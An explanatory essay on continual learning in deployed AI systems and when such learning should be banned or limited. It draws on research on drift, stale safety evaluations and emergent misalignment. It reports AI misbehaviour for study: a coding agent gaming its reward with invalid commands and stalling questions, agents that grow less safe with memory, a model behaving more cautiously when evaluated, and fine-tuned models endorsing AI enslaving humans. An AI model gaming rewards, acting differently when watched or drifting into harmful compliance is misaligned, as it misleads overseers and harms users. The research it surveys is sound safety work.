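# Which tasks should be off limits to AI systems that keep learning in deployment

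## What does it mean for a system to keep learning in deployment?

An AI system keeps learning in deployment if its behaviour continues to change, automatically and lastingly, because of what it encounters in use. Researchers call this continual learning. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) observes that most AI systems still stay static after release while the world around them changes. Developers train a model by adjusting the numerical parameters, or weights, that determine its output, then fix those weights, test the result and release it. A frozen system is one whose behaviour does not change until its developer releases a new version. Hospitals, factories, software firms and regulators have to decide which tasks to give to systems that keep learning, knowing that after some months the system in use is no longer the one that testers examined.

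Oxford researcher Fazl Barez compares a frozen and a learning version of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). In the frozen version, developers train CodeBot on code up to a cutoff date, fix its weights, evaluate it and release it. Programmers use it unchanged for months, until the developers have collected enough feedback to train, evaluate and release a successor. In the learning version, CodeBot's weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By month six, the weights differ from those in month one and from those the evaluators tested.

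Suppose those evaluators found that CodeBot refuses to write malware. For the frozen version, that finding holds until the next release. In the learning version, users push back on refusals, and many of them are security professionals with a legitimate need or developers who are just annoyed. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it learns that people who push back usually have a good reason. Over thousands of conversations it becomes less likely to refuse, even though nobody has attacked it, and the evaluators' finding then applies to an earlier version of CodeBot.

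### Four levels

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four levels by where adaptation takes place. Three are levels of continual learning, and the other, frozen systems, is included for contrast.

- A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next. A spam filter of this type sorts mail by the patterns it learned in training, however often its owner fishes a wanted message out of the junk folder.
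- In-context learning lasts for one session. A user tells a chatbot that she cooks without nuts, and its recipes leave out nuts until she opens a new conversation.
- Storage-based learning uses an external store, which the system writes to and reads from in later sessions while its weights stay fixed. With its memory feature on, the same chatbot still leaves out the nuts next month. Agents that keep files of notes or reusable skills also belong here.
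- Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters after release. A spam filter that adjusts its weights each time somebody presses the "junk" button learns in this way, and so does the learning version of CodeBot.

One system can combine several levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe them all with the same formalism. After turn *t* of session *s*, a system has an internal state *z*(*s*,*t*), which may include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories and weights. An update rule computes the next state from the latest input, the system's output and any feedback from the environment. The system then draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*). In a frozen system, *z*(*s*,*t*) always equals the starting state *z*(0,0), so the distribution depends only on *x*, and a test at release is informative about every later user who enters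 *x*. If the state can change, the same *x* may lead to a different distribution next week or for another user.

A learner's trajectory is the path its behaviour takes over many updates. Two copies of the same release follow different trajectories when they interact with different users, and a release test samples only the behaviour they both start with.

### Does memory count?

Barez's essay and the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues differ on whether stored memory counts as continual learning, even though Barez is an author of both. In the essay, he counts only changes to the weights, and says a chatbot that recalls a name or reads an uploaded file is looking something up. His reason is that somebody can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas removing harmful patterns from the weights would mean editing the parameters in a way that, as of January 2026, he wrote that nobody knew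 how to do reliably. Pacchiardi and colleagues start from behaviour. Past experience can affect a system's output through its context, stored notes or weights, so any of these can make the system behave differently from the version that evaluators tested.

Other researchers disagree about whether continual learning requires a model's parameters to change. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, write that it "typically" does. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define it as the ability to improve through sequential experience, and they test agents that learn from their context or from a dedicated memory. Their results are a reason to consider memory too. Agents often overfitted to what they had just observed or failed to reuse what they had learned. The dedicated memory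 systems did not fix these problems, and they performed worse than plain in-context learning.

Official definitions do not settle whether a system must change its parameters to count as learning. The international standard ISO/IEC *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines continual learning as incremental training during the operation phase of a system's life. Engineers mostly use "training" to mean adjusting parameters, which favours the narrow reading, though the standard refers to training a system, not a model. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the Act also covers frozen systems. The guidelines describe adaptiveness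 as a self-learning capability that can lead a system to give different results for the same inputs. A chatbot with a growing memory can meet that description even if its parameters stay the same. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Both views cause problems for a rule about tasks. A rule against continual learning in Barez's sense would allow an assistant with fixed weights and a growing memory. Such an assistant, advising ward staff on doses, might store the note "patients here tolerate high doses well" after seeing one patient for whom that was correct. The note would change its advice about the next patient, just as a change to its weights would. The broad sense covers this case, but taken literally it also covers nearly every chatbot, because chatbots learn within a conversation.

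A better dividing line is how long a change lasts. What a system picks up only within a session disappears when the session ends, and the system returns to the starting state that was tested, but stored memories and altered weights remain. From here on, continual learning means lasting change to a system's memory or parameters, and an update is one such change. Very long sessions are harder to classify. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that language models already lose accuracy and become more likely to break safety rules over many turns, so an agent whose single session runs for weeks belongs with the systems that have memory.

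Barez's point about repair still matters when something goes wrong, but how easily a system can be repaired does not depend only on whether it stores what it learns in memory or in weights. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a 2026 forum post, favours memories in plain language that people can read, edit and roll back, but notes that a memory may instead consist of vector embeddings, which are strings of numbers that people cannot interpret. Engineers can repair weights crudely by restoring a saved copy, but this erases everything the system has learned since the copy was made, both good and bad.

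### Who approves an update, and how far it reaches

Frozen systems also change, through approved retraining, in which people test and release each new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from continual learning, along with one-off fine-tuning (extra training on chosen data) that a user starts, because neither adapts continuously and by itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, uses the term more loosely, applying it to a loop that is approved retraining. Engineers identify a gap in what a robot can do, collect experience aimed at that gap and update the model offline. They then check old and new tasks together with the safety constraints, and deploy the model only after it has met conditions they set beforehand. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between periodic retraining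 and a learner that decides when and how to update without human intervention.

How often a system is updated does not determine whether the updates are approved retraining or automatic. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* mentions the possibility of updating a chatbot every hour with new knowledge from the internet. Even at that rate, it is approved retraining if a person examines the test results and approves each release. If a script trains, tests and publishes overnight without human review, the updates are automatic, a word that ISO/IEC reserves for processes that function without human intervention under specified conditions.

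Human approval of an update is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for updates to the software that plans a self-driving car's path. The paper compares it with three earlier driving benchmarks and protocols, none of which scores an update against the version it started from or counts the cases that got worse. A reviewer relying on such tests could approve a car that drives better on average but can no longer handle a particular junction.

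Updates also differ in how many copies of a system they change. A shared update changes every copy, while a local one changes only the copy that a single user, hospital or machine works with. Learning within a session is naturally local, whereas designers can make storage-based and parameter-based learning either shared or local. A faulty shared update reaches everybody at once, but testers have only one current version to examine and the maker has only one to withdraw. A faulty local update harms fewer people, but local updating produces thousands of diverging copies, most of which no tester will ever see. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge it infeasible to test after every step where updates are frequent and specific to each user.

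More testing can also cause problems. Barez warns that a system may learn from its evaluations and get better at passing them without getting safer. The test environments that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose would avoid at least the direct form of this problem by pausing the system's learning during each measurement.

### Distribution shift and drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in deployment and those its makers used to train or test it. It affects frozen systems too. For example, a CodeBot with a January cutoff has no information about a programming library released in March. Coping with such changes is one of the main attractions of continual learning.

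The shift can also come from another AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital in which one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the rating to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a ward monitor uses it to set alarm thresholds, tight for high-risk patients and loose for the rest. The first system's maker then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent population, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But a "high-risk" score now refers to a different group of patients from the one the other makers used to validate their products, so the ward monitor may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

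Drift is a gradual change in a learner's behaviour away from what its testers saw. Engineers sometimes also use the word for changes in the data, but here it refers only to the learner. CodeBot's softening refusals are one example. Barez imagines two more. CodeBot could learn more about exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it, or it could become more cautious in conversations that resemble an evaluation.

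The evidence for these scenarios is indirect. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite side effects of one-off training. Rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made an OpenAI model mention goblins more often, and fine-tuning models on narrow bad behaviours made them misbehave in much wider settings. They consider similar effects plausible under lasting continual learning. Drift and distribution shift can also reinforce each other, because a system's outputs influence what its users do next and therefore what it learns from.

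### What "off limits" can mean

Calling a task off limits to learning systems could mean any of three rules. A complete ban would keep the system that suggests doses of anaesthetic, for example, out of the operating theatre. A ban on learning would let hospitals use the system, but it could change only through approved retraining between versions. A limit on learning would let it adapt to patients during use, as long as its suggestions, or the changes in its behaviour, stayed within fixed bounds.

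Complete bans rest mostly on objections that also apply to systems that don't learn after deployment, such as a doubt whether any machine should make the decision. Only systems that keep learning raise the choice between turning the learning off and keeping it within set limits. European law already contains a version of the second option. Under *Recital 128* of the AI Act, changes in a system that continues to learn do not make it a new system that needs a new assessment, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and had them assessed. CERRE adds that the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

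Learning in deployment could be limited in several ways. Barez suggests a maximum distance that a system may drift from its tested state, with automatic re-evaluation if it goes further, or an architecture that separates the components responsible for safety behaviour from those that learn. He describes these proposals as not fully developed. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a cap on the experience a system may accumulate, and circuit breakers that pause or roll back learning.

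The right rule for a task depends on four considerations. One is how predictable the learning system can be made. A filter that adjusts a single threshold within a narrow range is much easier to predict than a general assistant that changes its own weights.

It also matters whether people can undo the harm when the system makes a mistake, as they can with a misfiled email but not with a fatal overdose.

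Mistakes also have to become apparent in time. The feedback delay is the time between an action and reliable evidence of whether it was right. For a spam filter, this may be an hour. An employer may need years to find out whether a hiring system chose well, and may never find out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

The last consideration is whether there is a bounding guarantee, which is a justified claim that a given harm will stay impossible, or rarer than a stated rate, whatever the system learns. For example, a steel barrier that a robot arm cannot reach past supports such a claim for the people behind it, because no software update can move the barrier.

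## Why not freeze every system?

The simplest rule would be to ban learning in deployment for every task, but that would give up whatever the systems would have gained by learning. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Parnian Behdin, Kevin Roice and Golnaz Mesbahi of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute make the strongest case that this loss would be large. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to get more reward.

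Frozen policies have had some famous successes. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a frozen policy, and researchers have used another to steer balloons through the stratosphere. Behdin and colleagues argue that these settings hardly changed, were easy to simulate, or involved only a short or local deployment.

### When learning should not stop

Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, which has two conditions. The system must be unable to reach the best policy, either because it is too small to represent that policy or because finding it would take too much time, data or computing power. The system must also keep receiving a reward that shows how well it is doing. A checkers program that has solved the game fails the first condition, since more learning cannot improve its play. A robot vacuum cleaner may fail the second in a home, where it gets feedback only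 now and then, but in a factory, instruments can score everything it does.

If both conditions hold, any policy the system settles on will be inadequate in some situations it later meets, and the system can use the reward to improve it. A system that stops learning gives up that improvement. Behdin and colleagues conclude that the best agents, meaning those that earn the most reward, never stop learning.

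They identify four sources of change after release:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. A recommender that keeps suggesting one type of video alters what its viewers like.
- The surroundings change by themselves, as seasons turn, hardware ages and markets move.
- People change the goal, for example by adding a safety constraint.
- New situations come up that no finite training could have covered. Some are "black swans", rare and very costly events that a system may treat as impossible.

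Gradual change in the surroundings is the most convincing of these four reasons for automatic learning, and it is the one Behdin and colleagues test. The other three are weaker. People usually know when they have changed a goal, so they can build the change into the next release. A system that learns about a rare disaster from its reward has to go through the disaster first. The recommender can also earn more reward by making its viewers easier to please, which may not benefit them.

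### The Rusting Pendulum

In the standard Pendulum task, a program applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it upright and hold it there. The reward at each step is −(*θ*² + 0.1*ω*² + 0.001*A*²), where *θ* is the rod's angle from upright, *ω* its angular velocity and *A* the torque. The highest possible reward is zero, when the rod is upright and still with no torque applied. In Rusting Pendulum, Behdin and colleagues add a damping term, −*bω*, to the rod's equation of motion and increase *b* roughly with the square of time, as if rust were building up in the hinge.

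One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps without a reset. The researchers copied its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without updating them. Once the learner had mastered the task, the frozen copies did as well as it did with a clean hinge. They did worse when the hinge rusted because they had never learned the larger torques that a stiff joint needs, while the learner stayed close to its best. The researchers saw the same trend across 30 runs.

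So freezing doesn't hurt performance where nothing drifts. On the rusty hinge, the loss depends on how fast the rust builds up compared with the 30,000-step interval, and the researchers chose both. They add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. The rod can also fall any number of times without damage, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm a bad update could do.

Behdin and colleagues point out that policies trained in simulation often fail on physical robots, whose friction and mass are hard to model and whose joints wear out. Better methods have cut the number of real-world examples a robot needs to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000, but a robot trained this way still stops learning once it is deployed.

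### Cursor Tab and Lyft

The paper's main evidence from practice comes from two commercial systems. One is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it for the programmer to accept with the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) is the company's own account of the system, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model maximizes its reward by showing the suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

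Cursor's training method requires responses to the current version of the model, so the company releases a version, collects users' reactions and prepares the next step of training within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If traffic stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer useless interruptions.

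Those figures compare the new model with its predecessor, not with a model that Cursor trained once on the same feedback and then froze. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for Copilot, a rival tool, after GitHub built a new custom model. The two companies started from different baselines, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a new release can evidently bring this kind of gain too.

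Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, used online learning to decide which driver to send to which rider. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that the system keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of what a driver in state *s*, roughly a place and time, will earn over the next few hours. After each match it corrects the estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*(*r* + *γ*^*d* *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))

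Here *r* is the fare, *s*′ is the driver's state at the destination, and *d* is the length of the trip. The factor *γ* discounts later earnings, and *α* sets the size of the correction. The system then favours matches that take drivers to places where they will earn more.

In 2021 Lyft tested the new method by switching whole markets back and forth between it and the old one, and discarded the data from around each switch. If it had tested the method on only half its users, both halves would have shared the same drivers. With the new method, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and riders' cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the added revenue at over $30 million a year.

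Lyft's old method, however, ignored where a trip would leave the driver, so the experiment tested two changes together, looking ahead and learning in real time. Uber also looks ahead, but it retrains its estimates weekly on past trips. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports that in similar switching experiments, drivers' earnings rose by 0.52% and riders' cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber has since deployed the method in more than 400 cities. Its results suggest that a good part of Lyft's gain came from looking ahead, but the gap between 2.2% and 3% does not measure the value of online learning, because Uber's markets and previous algorithm differ from Lyft's.

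### How frozen models age in hospitals

Hospital data give a clearer measure of the downside of freezing a model. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model estimates how likely a child is to be admitted before a doctor has examined them. Adding up a day's probabilities predicts how many beds the hospital will need. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data, then simulated its use over the next five years, comparing a frozen version with nine retraining schedules.

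The frozen model's forecast was wrong by an average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. With weekly retraining, the 2024 error was 1.8 beds. The frozen model could still rank patients fairly well. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one, fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. But its probabilities had become too low, so a hospital relying on it would have prepared too few beds. Most of the decline came after January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave.

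The same group found a similar pattern at a Perth hospital that also treats adults. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), they trained a model on 133,814 visits and tested it on 455,496 later ones, spread over six years. The frozen version was wrong by 7.42 beds a day on average, and the retrained versions by 4.0 to 4.5. Even with retraining, the error grew over time.

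Some frozen models last longer. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong public hospitals, reports that a model trained on patients from 2008 still predicted deaths among 2018 patients with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on 2017 data. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a model can keep a good score while its probabilities become inaccurate, as happened in Perth.

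### The risks of locking

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues asked whether regulators should allow only the version of a medical algorithm that its maker submitted for review (a "locked" regime) or also allow algorithms that adapt. They warn that subtle, often unrecognised parameter updates or new types of data can cause large, costly mistakes (quoted in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*). Locking prevents the updates, but a locked algorithm can still make mistakes when the data change.

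Babic and colleagues want regulators to check whether an algorithm is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. That calls for continuous monitoring, which they prioritize over plans written in advance for future changes, such as those the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was then considering. This is a good argument against locking an algorithm and leaving it unmonitored. It does not show that the algorithm should update itself, because people can also use monitoring to decide when to retrain it.

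Behdin and colleagues argue that release tests go out of date as conditions change, even if the policy stays fixed. The fixed policy then either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This is their answer to the safety objection that release tests stop being valid once a policy changes. They add that a learner might adapt to new safety rules without training from scratch. They still want operators to monitor the learner and keep a fallback policy to switch to if it behaves unexpectedly.

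The Perth results support the point about degradation. The claim about intervention is weaker because Behdin and colleagues offer no evidence that people make matters worse when they test and release a new version. The danger of an outdated policy also doesn't show that an untested update is safer.

### How much does retraining recover?

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of learning, but they object that performance then follows a sawtooth, falling until somebody retrains the system and then jumping back up. The amount of performance lost depends on how fast conditions change and how often people retrain. The study at Perth Children's Hospital provides data for estimating that loss. The last column below is calculated from Williams and colleagues' reported averages.

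| Retraining interval | Average error (beds a day) | Share of weekly retraining's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 2.57 | 100% |
| Month | 2.73 | 97% |
| Six months | 3.53 | 81% |
| Year | 4.08 | 71% |
| Three years | 5.86 | 36% |
| Never | 7.69 | 0% |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly, and it needed a quarter of the computing. A full retraining run took about five minutes on the hospital network's hardware, which would leave people plenty of time to test each version. The study did not include a model that updated after every patient. Such a model might have done better, but probably not by much, since weekly retraining gained so little over monthly.

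The timing of updates can matter as well as their frequency. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate a model that predicts death within two weeks. Updating the model when a statistical test detected a shift in the incoming data worked better than updating at fixed intervals. They also report that during the pandemic the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than a locked model's. That figure looks implausible because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The finding about timing is more useful, and it does not require automatic updates, since a shift detector can instead alert the people who retrain the model. The best settings used a 120-day updating interval, which is slow enough for human review.

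Approved retraining falls behind when conditions change within hours. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, Azagirre and colleagues saw Lyft's estimates of drivers' earnings rise with demand and return to normal within days. A monthly release would have missed the whole episode. But a frozen model that takes current demand as an input could still have responded to some of the change.

### Bad rewards and final errors

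A learner improves only at what its reward measures. Cursor saw this with Composer, a coding agent that it updates from users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two failures in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It edited code less and less often until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

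Composer's engineers argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than a simulated benchmark does, so each one serves as a bug report. That is reasonable for Composer, whose users react within an hour and whose engineers test every new version before release. It would be much less reassuring for a system that sets drug doses, because an error could harm a patient before anyone fixed it.

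Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases where rewards exist and can be trusted, and acknowledge that rewards may be delayed or misleading. Yet they treat click-through and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. A company can measure these rates accurately and still be measuring the wrong thing. GitHub found that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to optimise for how much of the suggested code programmers kept.

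The argument is weakest when errors are irreversible. Researchers commonly score continual learners by their long-run average reward. Behdin and colleagues point out that this measure makes sense only if the average does not depend on where the system starts, and that irreversible failures and shutdowns break this condition in many real systems. Suppose one machine earns 10 points a day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of destroying itself, after which it earns nothing. Another earns 9 points a day with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Both will eventually fail, so both have a long-run average of zero, although the first lasts under three years on average and the second more than 270. Behdin and colleagues recommend other measures for such cases, but the failures would still be irreversible.

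### The comparison a rule needs

To decide whether a task justifies continual learning, a regulator or buyer needs to compare the learner with the best alternative that does not update itself. That may be a frozen system if the task is stable, but otherwise it will be one that people retrain and test as often as practical. Both systems should have the same inputs and underlying method, so that only the learning differs. Lyft could run this test by alternating between its real-time estimates and estimates from a model it retrains every week. The comparison should also measure harm separately from average performance, because a small average gain can hide a rare disaster.

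The case for continual learning can depend on whether the alternative is a frozen model or one that is retrained periodically. At Perth Children's Hospital, retraining monthly instead of never cut the average error by about five beds a day, while retraining weekly instead of monthly cut it by less than a fifth of a bed. A continual learner there would have to improve on weekly retraining by enough to justify the risk of untested updates.

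## How far can a learner's behaviour be predicted?

The risk of an untested update depends partly on whether people can predict what the system will do afterwards. They might try to predict its exact outputs, its average performance, or the limits of what it could come to do. Suppose a hospital uses a very simple learner, a running average, to forecast tomorrow's admissions. Each day it updates *m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*x*, where *m* is the forecast and *x* is the number of patients admitted that day. Nobody can predict its exact forecast for a given day next March, because that depends on every admission until then. Its average error is easier to estimate from past years, as long as next year resembles them. Its limits are certain, because a forecast that starts between 0 and 80 will stay in that range if the hospital can admit at most 80 patients a day.

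Deciding whether to allow a system to do a task rarely requires predicting its exact outputs. Even a frozen chatbot draws its answers at random, and people still use it. Knowing the system's average performance is enough where mistakes are small and people can correct them, as with hospital bed forecasts or code suggestions. Where one mistake can kill, people need to know the limits of what the system might do. A system that suggests drug doses might improve on average every month and still come to suggest a fatal dose in some rare combination of circumstances.

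An average can also mislead if it covers the wrong tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) lose previously mastered skills as they adapt to new work. This happened whether the agents changed their weights, memory, stored skills or workflow. Earlier studies of such agents measured only their progress on new tasks, so they would have missed the loss.

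### The loop between a system and its users

In Pacchiardi and colleagues' model, a system's output depends on its internal state as well as the current input, and each interaction updates the state. This creates a loop when an output influences the next input, as when a user reacts to an answer or an agent's choice of tool affects its next input. Predicting the next hundred updates therefore also requires predicting what users will do.

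A language model's state is too large to predict directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile, much as psychologists describe people by their traits rather than their full histories. The profile covers what the system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities), such as how often it refuses harmful requests. It leaves out the system's tools and permissions, and individual facts such as a memorised password, so two copies with the same profile could do very different amounts of harm.

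Evaluators then have to map the profiles a system can reach, which tells them about its limits, and forecast where a particular copy is heading. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the mathematics of dynamical systems to identify an obstacle to each.

### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works if similar states and similar inputs lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system they do not, because tiny differences grow exponentially. Meteorologists understand the equations of the atmosphere well but can't forecast the weather months ahead, because they can't measure today's weather precisely enough.

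Suppose a forecaster's estimate of a learner's state is off by 0.001 on some scale, and that an error of 0.1 would make the forecast useless. If differences grow by a factor of *e*^0.1 (about 1.105) with each update, the error after *n* updates is

0.001 × *e*^(0.1*n*).

The error reaches 0.1 when *n* = ln(100)/0.1, or after about 46 updates. For a system that updates every hour, that is less than two days. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would add only about 23 updates. These numbers are illustrative. The growth rate, here 0.1, is called the Lyapunov exponent.

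An update rule is contractive if it shrinks differences instead, as the hospital's running average does. If two copies start with different forecasts and then see the same admissions, the gap between them shrinks by 10% each day. An initial error of 0.001 falls to about 0.000008 after 46 updates. Even if every update added a new error of up to 0.001, the total would never exceed 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

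The same factor of 0.9 that makes the learner stable also makes it forget. Each update multiplies the influence of a past day's admissions by 0.9, so only about a tenth of it remains after 22 updates. This suits a forecast of hospital beds, but not an assistant that has to remember a patient's allergy for years.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible in learners built on language models, but they do not demonstrate it. They find it plausible because these systems process memories through complicated non-linear operations, and because the loss landscape (how a model's error varies with its weights) has features associated with chaotic dynamics. Small differences can grow even in a system with randomness. Interaction with users can make a learner more or less stable, and researchers have found chaos even in very simple reinforcement learners that interact with their environment.

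### More than one place to end up

The second obstacle is that tests which always start a learner from similar states can miss other behaviours it could reach. An attractor is a region of states towards which a system's trajectories converge, and its basin is the set of starting points from which they do so. A marble released on uneven ground rolls into the hollow below it, so someone who always releases it from the same slope will never find the other hollows.

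Learners could have several attractors because what they have already learned affects what they learn next. A stored memory influences which memories an agent retrieves, and the resulting behaviour can create more memories of the same type. Users can also make an attractor harder to leave, for example by giving good ratings to an assistant that has started to flatter them. The number of attractors a system has does not determine whether it is chaotic.

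It is much easier to prove that a learner is chaotic or can reach harmful behaviour than to rule either out. If two trajectories start almost identically and diverge exponentially, that is evidence of chaos, and a single trajectory that settles into harmful behaviour proves that the learner can reach it. But however many trajectories have been tested without a problem, an untested one could still go wrong.

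Good test results can still support a claim about how often a learner goes wrong. If testers sample 300 trajectories independently and all of them end well, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of trajectories sampled in the same way would end badly. With 100,000 copies in use, almost 1,000 could still end badly. The estimate also doesn't hold if real users behave differently from the simulated ones, and an attacker will look for the sequence of inputs that the testers missed.

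### What happens when weights change

The best-known unexpected side effect of training is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave such answers. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

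The researchers then trained another model on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the code made the difference. Someone who checked only the code in the two training sets would have had no reason to expect such different results.

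The researchers also tested a smaller model every 10 training steps. The probabilities of misaligned answers changed in similar ways in models trained on secure and insecure code for about 40 steps, and only then began to diverge. Early tests would therefore have given little warning. Stopping training early was not a simple solution either, because the model was still getting better at its assigned task as the misalignment grew.

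These experiments changed the weights, as a parameter-based learner would, but the researchers trained the models only once, on deliberately bad data. The results show that a narrow update can have broad effects, but not how often ordinary use would produce such an update. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the misalignment and even to protect the model against further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. So a forecast based on the content of the training data can fail because of a superficial feature such as length.

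Gradual change is easier to forecast. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had two models train themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. They tested the models every 10 steps for 200 steps, and the share of safe responses to harmful requests declined fairly steadily, even though the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. This training is closer to continual learning than fine-tuning on insecure code is, though the models were practising on their own problems and not serving users.

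### What happens when only memory changes

Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent whose weights stayed fixed while it stored lessons from earlier work. Before it had stored any lessons, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary software tasks, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In a simulation of customer service, researchers let an agent build up memories over 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every tenth round. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that, shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds earn good ratings. Anyone extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have predicted no trouble. The result shows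 that one ordinary event can change a learner's behaviour, although ten questions make a coarse test and the result does not show how common such collapses are.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general pattern by letting agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then testing them on harmful ones. To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the results, they also replaced the learned experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing tasks the agents carried out.

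| Model | Before learning | With learned experience | With an equally long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Every model's safety fell by 5 to 16 percentage points, and prompt length explained little of the drop. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the content of the memories, which recorded how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. None of the models recovered with further learning, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. In this case the direction of drift was quite predictable, although its size varied between models.

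Measuring such drift in real use is harder because the work changes along with the memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on messages from the period before the collapse of Enron, the American energy company. Privacy breaches and other violations accumulated both with and without memory, as the number of emails grew and their subjects became more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from that of the changing emails, they saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions, asked the agent the same 40 questions each time without letting it store anything new, and compared its answers with those of an agent without memory.

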